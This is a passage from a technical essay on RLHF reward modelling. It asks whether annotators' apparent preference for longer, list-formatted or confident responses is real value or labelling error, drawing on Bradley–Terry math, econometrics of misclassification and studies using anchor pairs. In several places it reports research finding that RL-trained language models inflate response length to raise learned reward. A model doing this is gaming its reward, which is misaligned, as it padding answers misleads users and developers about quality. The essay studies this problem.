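| Real value of the extra length, γg | Longer response truly better | Errors needed to produce 75% |
|---|---|---|
| −ln 3 | 25% | flip 2/3 of the labels that should favour the shorter response |
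| 0 | 50% | flip 1/2 of them |
| ½ ln 3 | 63% | flip 32% of them |
| ln 3 | 75% | none |
| ln 9 | 90% | flip 1/6 of the labels that should favour the longer response |

In the first row, people prefer brevity, but the errors more than cancel out this preference. A weak association between length and choice therefore does not prove that errors about length are rare. In the data from *Preference learning in shades of gray*, chosen responses averaged about 956 characters and rejected ones 940. This small difference could come from annotators who hardly care about length, or from annotators who dislike padding but often mistake it for thoroughness.

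The choice of γ can also reverse which response is better. In the milk question, the responses are 150 and 20 words long, so g is 130 words. Suppose the long response is 1 point worse apart from its length, and β is about 0.015 points per word, which makes the length term βg equal to 2. The total gap is then 1 point in favour of the long response, and annotators pick it 73% of the time. The long response is better by 1 point if the length term is a real preference, but the short one is better by 1 point if the term is error. In the second case, annotators who made no errors would pick the long response only 27% of the time, and the actual annotators flip 63% of the labels that should favour the short one. A reward model trained on these labels scores the long response 1 point higher in both cases.

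The argument also applies to neural reward models, which usually have no separate coefficient for length. A developer can subtract any function of length from the fitted reward and attribute the subtracted part to labeling errors.

### Why the fitted model shows no sign of trouble

The length gap is itself a difference between two scores, one for each response. The total reward gap can therefore be written as

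d + βg = [r(a) + βℓ(a)] − [r(b) + βℓ(b)].

This is the Bradley–Terry model with r + βℓ as the reward. Given enough data, a reward model trained on annotator 2's labels learns this function and predicts the observed choice probabilities perfectly. Testing it on new labels from the same annotators does not reveal the errors, because the new labels contain the same errors. Accuracy and calibration are the same for both annotators.

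*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves a more general version. It uses the log-odds of a choice, log(q / (1 − q)), which equal the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model. In Xing's model, they equal the true reward gap multiplied by the annotator's attention, plus a "default", a pull towards one response that does not come from weighing its merits. If attention is the same in every pair and the default is a difference between the two responses' scores, the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly. The fitted reward then absorbs the default, and it ranks a pair wrongly whenever the default favours the worse response by more than the reward gap multiplied by attention. Xing also shows that any set of rewards can explain any set of choice probabilities if the defaults are free to vary, an ambiguity that a larger network cannot remove.

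*Reward Bias Substitution* also notes that preference data can leave a spurious feature indistinguishable from a relevant one at any sample size. An unknown length term shifts long responses more than short ones, so it can change their ranking, unlike the constant c(x), which is harmless because it depends only on the prompt.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* split a test set of human preferences into pairs where the chosen response was longer (58% of the total) and pairs where it was shorter (40%). A standard reward model agreed with the label in 80% of the first group and 59% of the second. The paper attributes this difference to raters who favour length too much, but annotator 1, who makes no errors, would also produce such a difference. In pairs that are equal apart from length, with βg = ln 3, a perfect reward model always scores the longer response higher,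 so it agrees with every label that favours the longer response and with none that favours the shorter one.

Some errors do produce labels that the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit. Suppose annotators notice which response is longer but not by how much. Three equally good responses to one prompt have 20, 85 and 150 words, and in each pair annotators flip half of the labels that should favour the shorter response, so they pick the longer one 75% of the time in all three pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap must then be ln 3 between the first two responses and between the last two, and hence ln 9 between the shortest and the longest. That gap implies that the longest should beat the shortest 90% of the time, but annotators pick it only 75% of the time. For the errors to be undetectable, the flip rate would have to grow with the length gap, from 1/2 at 65 words to 4/5 at 130 words.

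Uneven attention can cause a similar misfit. Xing gives an example with three responses worth 2, 1 and 0 points. In one version, annotators prefer the best response to each of the others 60% of the time, but prefer the middle one to the worst 88% of the time, because the worst one's faults are obvious next to the middle one. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks the middle response first, because it wins 64% of its comparisons and the best response wins only 60%.

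Xing's general test is to add up the log-odds around a loop of comparisons, from A to B, B to C and C back to A. Scores can reproduce the choices exactly if and only if every loop adds up to zero. A dataset with only two responses per prompt has no loops, so the test can't be used on it. Xing applied the test to 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between the answers of two language models, treating each model as an item. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in log-odds unexplained, a statistically significant excess over the roughly 2.5% expected from sampling noise. Xing cautions that pooling votes across prompts and voters can also produce such an excess. Whatever the cause, errors like annotator 2's would be in the other 95.8%, which scores reproduce.

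### Formatting, confident tone and other features

The derivation also works if ℓ measures any other feature that a single response has to some degree, because the gap in that feature is still a difference of scores. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts the characters, exclamation marks and bold markers in a response, and how many of its words repeat the user's question.

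Lists in human preference data show the same ambiguity. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a collection used to train several reward models. When only one response was formatted as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. If the responses were otherwise equal, this could reflect a real preference worth 0.64 points of reward, or lists could add no reward and annotators could have flipped 31% of the labels that should have favoured the response without one. When only one response contained technical jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time.

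Bharadwaj and colleagues also rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time and collected three new human judgments for each pair. The reward models contradicted the human majority in about 15% of the pairs for lists and more than half of the pairs for both jargon and vagueness. This is good evidence that the reward models had departed from human choices, but it cannot reveal mistakes that the new judges share with the original annotators.

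A preference for a confident tone is ambiguous in the same way. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on wrong answers, some stated directly and some prefaced with an admission of uncertainty. All five models preferred the direct version. They could have learned this from people who like direct answers or from people who mistake confidence for knowledge. The preference counts as a fault in this test because the test defines an uncertain wrong answer as better than a confident one.

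The argument does not cover position on the screen, because position is a property of the comparison, not of the response. If annotators favour whichever response comes first, swapping the two will change how often each one wins, even though their rewards stay the same. An experimenter can make this swap without altering either response, whereas changing a response's length requires rewriting it.

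### What researchers have measured about length

By 2023, developers had noticed that RLHF made responses longer but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. The best-known measurements are from *A Long Way to Go*, in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and then trained language models to score well on those reward models. The datasets were WebGPT, which contains human judgments of long answers to open-ended questions; Stack, which takes its labels from upvotes on technical questions; and RLCD, which consists of dialogues with automatically generated labels.

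| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the label favours the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
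| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The correlations are among eight responses to the same prompt. To find how much of the reward gain was due to length, Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, the reward hardly rose within these groups, so nearly all of the gain came from longer responses. For the last row, they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting models beat the original models about as often as models trained on the learned reward did. However, language models judged these comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may also favour length.

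The human labels favour the longer response in only 55.7% of pairs, whereas the learned rewards follow length closely. Part of this difference is a failure of learning. The reward models were uncertain about most pairs, and their confident predictions, including wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response. Better training might fix that, but it would not explain the preference in the labels. Annotators may have found slightly more value in the longer responses. Alternatively, they may have chosen the longer response for its length alone in 11.4% of pairs and favoured neither length in the rest. Singhal and colleagues allow that rewarding length may be legitimate.

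The correlation between length and learned reward also cannot distinguish Annotator 1 from Annotator 2. A reward model trained on either annotator's labels would learn r + βℓ, so the correlation would be the same.

Newer reward models do not all favour length. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with short and long versions of correct ones. An older model was more likely to pick the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, were less likely to pick the correct answer when it was long. Fein and colleagues can call both patterns errors because a mathematics problem, unlike most prompts, has a known answer, and a correct answer should beat a wrong one at any length.

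Longer responses also tend to get higher human ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Among responses to the same prompt, and after adjusting for other features, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, the strongest association of any feature they measured. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with ratings 2.14 points lower.

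Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. They may have been right, since a longer response has room for more facts, or they may have made annotator 2's mistake. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. This seems to reflect a real preference, since it matches their requests, but people who have noticed padding and complained about it may also be harder to fool with it.

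An experiment that changes length directly seems more promising. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The better document was nearly always longer. In a follow-up, they kept the "excellent" documents and had the model write new versions of the weaker ones, long enough to reverse the length gap. In 300 repeated comparisons, the lawyers' preference for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

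If we treat these pairs as alike, we can estimate the quality gap and the length term separately from the two percentages. The log-odds were 0.86 when the excellent document was longer and −0.25 when it was shorter, which implies a quality gap of about 0.30 and a length term of about 0.56. The length term could be a real preference, or it could be error if the lawyers flipped 30% of the labels that should have favoured the shorter document before the reversal and 24% after it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not separate length bias from quality, because the longer versions may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have changed other things.

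The size of the length gap had little effect in the original comparisons. The lawyers preferred the better document 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. Perhaps they noticed which document was longer but not by how much, in which case a reward of r + βℓ would describe their choices poorly.

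## Whether the Bradley–Terry form or simplicity can decide between the two

The formula for Annotator 2's flip rates looks contrived because the rates have to vary with both the reward gap and length. Real annotators may not err this way, and a simpler pattern of errors might be detectable from the labels. At least one such pattern is, but detecting it requires assumptions that are hard to defend for preference data.

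### A raised floor and a sideways shift

Suppose the flip rate depends on the length gap alone. Annotator 3 gives length no credit, but when the shorter response is truly better, annotator 3 wrongly picks the longer one with a probability e that is the same however much better the shorter one is. As before, d is the gap in reward apart from length, and it is positive when the longer response is better. Annotator 3 picks the longer response with probability

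e + (1 − e)σ(d),

while annotator 1, who really values length, picks it with probability σ(d + βg). The table compares a length preference worth ln 3 with a flip rate of 50%.

| Gap d apart from length | Annotator 1 picks the longer response | Annotator 3 picks the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 5% | 51% |
| −2 | 29% | 56% |
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 96% | 94% |
| 4 | 99% | 99% |

If we plot these probabilities against d, a real preference for length moves the whole curve sideways, and it still falls towards zero on the left. Annotator 3's errors raise the floor of the curve to 50%. The two annotators' probabilities are identical when the responses are equal in content, and nearly identical when the longer one is better. But when the longer one is worse by 4 points, twenty labels would usually be enough to tell the annotators apart.

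A dataset can contain both effects. Let γ be the real value of each word, e₋ the flip rate when the shorter response is truly better, and e₊ the flip rate when the longer one is. Then

P(longer response chosen) = e₋ + (1 − e₊ − e₋) σ(d + γg).

This is the general equation for noisy labels with the Bradley–Terry probability in place of p. At a fixed length gap, the curve has a floor of e₋ and a ceiling of 1 − e₊. Once we know both, the curve's horizontal position gives γ.

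The idea comes from economics, where survey respondents misreport yes-or-no facts about themselves. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, proposed estimating the two error rates together with the other coefficients. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, reviews the results. In simulations, misclassifying as few as 2% of the answers could bias the ordinary estimates considerably. In a US survey on job changes, the method estimated that 6% of people who had kept their jobs were recorded as having changed them, and that 31% of those who had changed jobs were recorded as having stayed. A more flexible version, which assumes no particular shape for the curve, gave 4% and 40%. The method doesn't need verified answers, only that the two error rates sum to less than 1.

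If the same method works for preference labels, a developer can separate error from preference without any clean data. The method needs a known link function (the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities), a content score that does not depend on length, pairs with extreme content gaps at each length gap, and errors that do not become less frequent as the content gap grows.

### The curve, the score and the extreme pairs

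The method relies heavily on the link function. Hug (2010), in *The Effect of Misclassifications in Probit Models*, points out that the data identify the error rates only through the assumed functional form. (A probit model is like the Bradley–Terry model but uses the normal distribution's curve.) Hug adds that this is still true when the error rates depend on the same variables as the choice itself. Length would be such a variable here, because it would affect both the reward gap and the flip rate.

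Hug also found that the fitting procedure depended strongly on its starting values and often failed to converge. In simulations with 1,000 to 5,000 observations, a plain probit model that ignored the errors was more accurate than Hug's method when the two error rates were equal but the method estimated them separately. Preference datasets are often much larger, which should reduce sampling error, but a larger sample does not show whether the curve is right.

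The flexible version of the method doesn't assume a curve, but it does require that items with higher true values be more likely to get the higher observed label. Annotator 3 can break this condition. When the longer response is 1 point worse and the flip rate is 50%, annotator 3 picks it 63% of the time. When two responses are equally good and equally long, annotator 3 picks each one 50% of the time. The longer response in the first pair is therefore picked more often than either response in the second, even though its reward gap is lower (−1 against 0).

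A raised floor may also reflect real preferences, because the Bradley–Terry curve with one coefficient for length assumes that everyone values length equally. Suppose half of the annotators give length no weight, while the other half value the length gap at 20 points. Together, they pick the longer response 75% of the time when d is 0 and 51% of the time when d is −4. These rates match annotator 3's, but nobody has made a mistake by their own standard. The floor shows that some annotators choose the longer response almost regardless of content. Whether this counts as error depends on the standard for the true label.

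The content score is hard to obtain in practice. A reward model trained on the same labels can't supply it, because the model learns r + βℓ instead of r. Separate graders could score the content, but they may give some credit for length too. If they add δ points per word, the curve moves sideways by (γ − δ)g instead of γg, and the developer gets the value of length wrong. The floor stays at the same height, so this mistake doesn't affect the estimated flip rates.

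They fail when the score contains random errors. Hausman notes that models of this kind also give inconsistent estimates when an explanatory variable is measured with error. For example, if 10% of the pairs with a score of −4 are really equal in content, Annotator 1 picks the longer response in 12% of the pairs with that score instead of 5%. A developer could mistake this for a flip rate of about 7%.

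Pairs with extreme reward gaps are rare in ordinary datasets. If rewards within a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance 1, as in the calculation by Sun and colleagues, and content is unrelated to length, the longer response is at least 4 points worse in about one pair in 430. A dataset of 300,000 pairs would have about 700 such pairs, spread over every length gap from a few words to several hundred. Developers could create more by planting serious mistakes in long responses.

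Mondal and Wang (2024), in *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes*, calculate what the data can show without an assumed curve. They use a variable that changes the true answer but has no effect on misreporting, such as randomly assigned eligibility for a job training programme. Let q_min and q_max be the lowest and highest observed probabilities as this variable changes. If the two error rates sum to at most 1, the true probability for an item with observed probability q lies between

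(q − q_min) / (1 − q_min) and q / q_max.

For preference labels, content quality would have to serve as this variable, with the length gap held fixed. Suppose annotator 3 labels a pair with equal content, where the longer response is truly better 50% of the time. If d ranges only from −1 to 1 in the dataset, the bounds on this probability are 32% and 87%. If d ranges from −4 to 4, they are 49% and 76%. The narrower interval still contains both the true value, 50%, and 75%, which would mean the annotator made no errors.

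The bounds stay wide because they do not assume that the shorter response is truly better in the pairs at −4. The Bradley–Terry curve adds this assumption, since it makes the shorter response almost certainly better there unless the length gap is itself worth several points. These pairs are then close to anchor points, which are items whose true label is certain from their features. The curve therefore narrows the bounds mostly by adding outside knowledge about a few extreme pairs.

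### Errors that fade as the gap grows

The method also assumes that annotators flip labels as often when the longer response is far worse as when the two responses are equally good. This is plausible if annotators pick the longer response without reading either, but not if they read both and give too much credit for length, because a large enough difference in content would then outweigh the extra credit.

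Annotator 2 makes the second kind of mistake. With a length term of ln 3, when the content is equal, annotator 2 flips half of the labels that should favour the shorter response. When the longer response is 4 points worse, annotator 2 flips only 3.5% of them and so picks the longer response 5% of the time, exactly as annotator 1 does. The curve has no raised floor, so the method attributes all of annotator 2's errors to a real preference for length.

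A mixture of the two mistakes can make the estimate more misleading. Suppose length is worth nothing, 10% of annotators pick the longer response without reading, and the other 90% read but overrate the longer response by ln 2.6, or about 0.96 points. When the content is equal, annotators then pick the longer response 75% of the time. The method finds a floor of 10%, which it reports as the flip rate, and a sideways shift of 0.96, which it reports as a real preference for length. A developer would conclude from this that about 3% of the labels on equal-content pairs are wrong, when the actual share is 25%.

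A raised floor is therefore useful evidence that some annotators ignore content, but a floor near zero does not rule out length-related error in the labels.

The method suits survey data better than preference data. A worker either changed jobs or did not, and someone who nearly stayed is not obviously more likely to misreport the change than someone who left without hesitation. In a preference comparison, the annotator's mistake is part of the judgment itself, and larger differences in quality are usually easier to notice. But some large differences are hard to notice. For example, a long legal memo that rests on an overturned case would be far worse than a short, correct one, yet a lawyer who reads both may miss the problem. Error rates may therefore fall as the difference in quality grows for some kinds of content but not for others.

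Lewbel (2000), in *Identification of the Binary Choice Model with Misclassification*, proves that the true choice model can be identified even when the curve is unknown and the error rates depend on the covariates in unknown ways. Mondal and Wang explain that Lewbel's approach uses a continuous variable that affects the true outcome and is independent of the error rates. Content quality would have to be that variable, but annotator 2's errors depend on it, so the result does not apply here.

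This kind of assumption can fail in economic data. *Correcting for Misclassified Binary Regressors Using Instrumental Variables* shows that error rates often vary with the variable they are assumed not to depend on, even in routine applications. The paper studies errors in an explanatory variable, so its results apply to preference labels only by analogy.

Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, studied errors in the outcome by linking survey answers about food stamps, a US welfare benefit, to administrative records of who had received them. Estimators that assume misreporting is unrelated to people's characteristics made the bias worse in every case they examined where that assumption was false. Estimators that allowed the errors to depend on people's characteristics performed well if they had either an accurate model of misreporting or validation data. A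 developer with only preference labels has no validation data and is still trying to find an accurate model of the errors.

### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Scientists often choose the simpler of two explanations that fit the data equally well. Simplicity seems to favour the explanation without label errors, because one coefficient can describe a preference for longer responses, while annotator 2's flip rates require a whole formula.

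Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine this kind of argument in a more general setting. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what a person wants from what the person does. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner, which contains all of the person's rationality, mistakes and biases, turns the reward function into behaviour, called the policy. An observer sees only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so scarce data is not a problem.

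Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy. For any reward function, we can choose a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. Someone who eats cake every day may love cake, or may hate it and have a planner that makes them eat it anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann then use an earlier theorem to show that whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, some compatible reward function makes its shortfall at least half of the largest possible one.

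Giving simpler explanations more weight usually weakens results like this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They construct three "degenerate" explanations of any policy. In the first, the planner ignores rewards and the reward is zero everywhere. In the second, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The third reverses both parts of the second, so the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the negative of the second's.

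The three degenerate explanations are at most slightly longer than the simplest possible explanation. In any explanation, the planner and reward function together produce the policy, so a program that describes them needs only a short addition to output the policy. A program that outputs the policy needs only a few more symbols to output one of the degenerate explanations.

Reversing signs also works on explanations that look reasonable. If a reward function R and a planner produce someone's behaviour, then −R and a planner that first changes the sign back produce the same behaviour. The second description is only a few symbols longer, but it implies that the person wants the opposite of everything they want under the first.

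Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable explanation, one that matches human judgments about which behaviour is irrational, is probably more complex than the degenerate ones. Such an explanation has to include the strength of each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect for wine. Judgments about rationality also vary between cultures, and a person's view of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Despite a very long search, nobody has found a simple procedure that separates people's goals from their mistakes.

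They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about the reward function or the planner, which it cannot infer from observation alone. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

### Objections to the simplicity argument

A fairly strong objection to the conjecture is that a reasonable explanation can be complex without being more complex than the behaviour it explains. If human behaviour comes from a reward function and a biased planner, the shortest program for the behaviour may contain both. In that case, the degenerate explanations would be slightly longer than the reasonable one, because they start from the policy.

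The argument may also prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and this division also has degenerate versions, such as one where the initial conditions are a complete record of history and the laws do nothing. Physicists still use simplicity successfully. But they mostly need laws that predict what will happen, and they can test those predictions with new experiments. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already predict everything the person will do, and still has to decide which part of the behaviour to respect and which part to correct.

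"A few more symbols" may also make a large difference. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a reversed explanation that needs ten more bits would start out about a thousand times less likely.

However, the number of extra bits depends on the programming language. An explanation's complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the single symbol "0" and all the others are extremely long. They exclude such languages by requiring basic operations, such as reversing a sign, to be short. This restriction is sensible, but the behaviour does not determine it. Choosing a language to favour the reasonable explanation would itself be a normative assumption.

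Other measures of simplicity do not clearly help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that versions of the degenerate explanations still have low complexity when the measure also counts running time. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three standard examples, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other degenerate explanations would split the complexity in whatever proportion the rule requires.

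### The same length term in two places

In preference data, the policy is the set of choice probabilities for all pairs. The reward function is r plus the true value of length, and the planner is the process that turns two rewards into a label, including any errors. The degenerate explanations have close counterparts here, although Armstrong and Mindermann's policies are deterministic and labels are partly random. Annotators might have no preferences and produce labels at the observed rates. They might make no errors, so that the fitted reward is exactly what they value. Or they might value the opposite and reverse every choice. The usual requirement that the two flip rates sum to less than 1 excludes the last case, and is itself a mild normative assumption.

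Simplicity does not favour annotator 1 over annotator 2. Both add βℓ to r and compare the totals. Annotator 1's reward function includes the addition, while annotator 2's reward function is r alone and the planner adds βℓ. A program for either annotator contains the same r, the same β, one addition and one comparison. The formula for annotator 2's flip rates is complicated because it describes the results of this process, but the process is as simple as annotator 1's. Statistical criteria that weigh a model's fit against its number of coefficients also give a tie, since the two models have the same fit and the same number of coefficients.

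This tie does not rely on the conjecture that reasonable explanations are complex, so objections to that conjecture do not break it. It also does not require a planner as strange as the one that makes a person eat cake they hate, because overrating a long answer is an ordinary human mistake.

A strict preference for simplicity would favour treating the length coefficient as all preference or all error, without deciding between the two. Either extreme needs only one number, whereas if annotators value length a little but also overrate it, we need one number for the real value of a word and another for the mistake. Simplicity seems a poor guide to real annotators, who may well enjoy some extra explanation and also mistake some padding for substance.

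A normative assumption can decide between the two. If a developer assumes that words which add no information add no reward, then annotators who favour padded responses are making errors. If the developer instead assumes that people who have read both responses know which one they like, the same choices are correct. More labels of the same kind cannot contradict either assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a strong hand. She decides to call, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could see that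 her decision used the cards and not Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wants the money, provided we had correctly understood what each step of her reasoning represented. For an annotator who picks a padded response, the corresponding evidence would show whether they mistook the padding for extra information or knew it was padding and liked it anyway.

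## What anchor points and clean subsets identify

Evidence about how annotators think is hard to get, and it is often easier to establish the true labels of some pairs and count how often annotators get them wrong. An anchor point is an item whose true label is certain, such as a pair in which only one response gets a sum right. A clean subset is a sample of items whose true labels someone has obtained separately, for instance by asking experts to study them at length. Both add information that the noisy labels lack, but only about errors on the items they cover. A developer who wants to correct the rest of the dataset has to assume that annotators err there in the same way.

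### How an anchor reveals a flip rate

At an item that is certainly positive, p is 1, and the general equation q = (1 − e₊)p + e₋(1 − p) becomes

q = 1 − e₊.

If annotators label a certainly positive item positive 92% of the time, the other 8% of their labels are wrong, so e₊ is 8% there. At a certainly negative item, the positive-label rate q equals e₋. Each anchor reveals only one of the two flip rates, because its true label is always the same.

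Under class-conditional noise, one positive and one negative anchor give the flip rates for the whole dataset, and we can find the anchors by looking for the highest and lowest values of q. This method fails under feature-dependent noise, where an item may have the highest q because its true label is certainly positive or because annotators are biased towards the positive label on similar items.

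Class-conditional noise can also be identifiable without exact anchors. Liu, Cheng and Zhang describe anchors as a stronger version of irreducibility, the condition used in Blanchard and colleagues' proof. An anchor set is a group of items that one class produces and the other never does. Irreducibility only requires groups in which the other class is as rare as we like. For example, when true labels are drawn from a Bradley–Terry model, no reward gap makes σ(gap) exactly 1, so no pair has a certain true label, but if gaps can be arbitrarily large, some pairs come as close to certainty as we want.

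If the gaps are limited, treating the most extreme pairs as anchors causes a small error. At a gap of 4, the true label favors the better response with probability 98.2%. If annotators flip 10% of positive labels and 20% of negative ones, they label such a pair positive 88.7% of the time. A developer who treats the pair as an anchor therefore estimates e₊ as 11.3% instead of 10%.

Estimating q at a single item is a larger practical problem. The older anchor method trains a model to predict the noisy labels, finds the item with the highest predicted probability for a class, and takes the flip rate from that one prediction. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) point out that one bad prediction can spoil the whole estimate, and that neural networks often predict these probabilities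 poorly. Their method uses a group of items instead. It trains a classifier on half of the data to score how likely each item is to have a positive label. It then selects the top-scoring items in the other half, with a minimum number required, and counts their labels.

De Juan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the estimated flip rate is at most

C(R + ε) + a sampling term of order 1/√m.

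Here m is the number of items in the group, and R is the smallest share of truly negative items that any group meeting the minimum size could have. ε measures how far the chosen group falls short of the best possible one. For two labels, C is 2 / (1 − e₊ − e₋). With flip rates of 10% and 20%, C is about 2.9. If the best group is 2% negative and the method finds it, the bound allows a bias of up to 5.7 percentage points, but the real bias is 1.4 points. In tests on a dataset of letters and another of handwritten digits, the new estimates' error kept falling as the sample grew, while the older method's error levelled off.

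These guarantees assume class-conditional noise. De Juan and colleagues say this assumption has worked well in practice even where the noise may vary between items, but there is no general guarantee that it will.

### Two worlds with the same anchors

Im and Grigas prove that anchors are not enough when flip rates can vary from item to item. Their proof uses three items, A, B and C. A is certainly positive and C is certainly negative, so both are anchors. Together they make up a quarter of the data, and B makes up the rest.

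The proof then compares two worlds that differ only at B. Let ρ be the upper limit on the sum of the two flip rates. In world 1, B is truly positive with probability 1/(2 − ρ), and annotators flip a fraction ρ/2 of its positive labels. In world 2, B is truly positive with probability (1 − ρ)/(2 − ρ), and annotators flip a fraction ρ/2 of its negative labels. The table gives the values for ρ = 0.4.

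| At item B | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of a positive label | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Flip rate e₊ when the true label is positive | 20% | 0 |
| Flip rate e₋ when the true label is negative | 0 | 20% |
| Observed probability of a positive label | 50% | 50% |

Annotators label B positive half the time in both worlds, and the flip rates at the anchors, A and C, are also the same. The two worlds are therefore observationally equivalent, but the best prediction for B is positive in world 1 and negative in world 2.

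A classifier that predicts the less likely label for B is wrong on B 62.5% of the time instead of 37.5%. This adds 25 points of error on three quarters of the data, about 19 points overall. A learner can choose one label and lose 19 points in one of the two worlds, or toss a coin and lose 9.4 points on average in each. The ρ/16 bound that Im and Grigas prove is only 2.5 points here, because their proof uses a general inequality that is loose for this example. The loss remains at any sample size, even under a standard condition that limits how many items can have true probabilities close to 50%.

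We could tell the two worlds apart if we had a rule for inferring the flip rates at B from those at the anchors. Suppose annotators flip 20% of the labels at A and none at C, and we assume that the same rates apply at B. Then B is truly positive with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, and we are in world 1. But annotators could also flip labels at these rates at A and C in world 2. Without such a rule, the anchors identify only the flip rates at the anchors.

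### Which pairs can serve as anchors

For preference data, the easiest anchors to make are pairs with an obvious difference in quality. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paired some responses with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time, so their flip rate on these pairs was under 3%. This is good evidence that they were paying attention, but not that they would notice a subtle fault.

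Applying such a low rate to ordinary pairs can mislead. Annotator 2, for example, flips only 3.5% of the labels that should favour the shorter response when the longer one is worse by 4 points, but flips half of them when the content is equal. A developer who applied the 3.5% rate to pairs with equal content would conclude that the longer response is truly better in 74% of them, instead of the correct 50%.

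Test questions hidden among the ordinary ones are another source of anchors. Liu and colleagues, who call them golden questions, argue that their answers should be known with certainty and that they should look like the rest of the data. Annotators who recognise a test question may answer it more carefully, and their flip rate on the test would then underestimate their flip rate on the other pairs. In an experiment with 90 annotators, Liu and colleagues compared realistic test pairs with obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Annotators who got every test question right were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who got at least one wrong, and this difference was larger with the realistic pairs.

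To find realistic pairs with certain answers, Liu and colleagues select those on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's preference matched the human label on more than 90% of the most confident tenth of pairs. However, this method can miss errors about length. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models' confident predictions mostly favoured the longer response. If golden questions came from such a model, the longer response would be correct in most of them, and an annotator who always picks the longer response would do very well. The questions would mostly measure how often annotators wrongly choose the shorter response, but the developer needs to know how often they wrongly choose the longer one. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts filter the candidates, but filtering can't add pairs that the reward model left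 out.

Selecting annotators by their agreement with researchers has a similar weakness. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), researchers asked 15 people per language to rate how certain 15 responses sounded, then shortlisted the six whose ratings best matched theirs. This is reasonable if the researchers' ratings are sound, but in a preference dataset, researchers who mistook length for quality would select annotators who make the same mistake.

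Pairs with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, avoid relying on anyone's taste. But even perfect anchors have trouble distinguishing annotator 1, who values length, from annotator 2. Suppose the better response is the one with the higher reward. Let d again be the reward gap apart from length, and βg the length term. The two explanations disagree about which response is better only when

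−βg < d < 0,

which means that the shorter response has better content, but by less than the length term. Outside this range, they agree on the true label. They also predict the same choices, so they imply the same flip rate, and an anchor there fits both equally well.

The milk question is inside the range, with d = −1 and a length term of 2. To make it an anchor, someone has to decide whether the padding adds any value, which is what the developer wanted to find out. Anchors outside the range are still useful for detecting annotators who ignore content altogether.

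### A reward model with two quality thresholds

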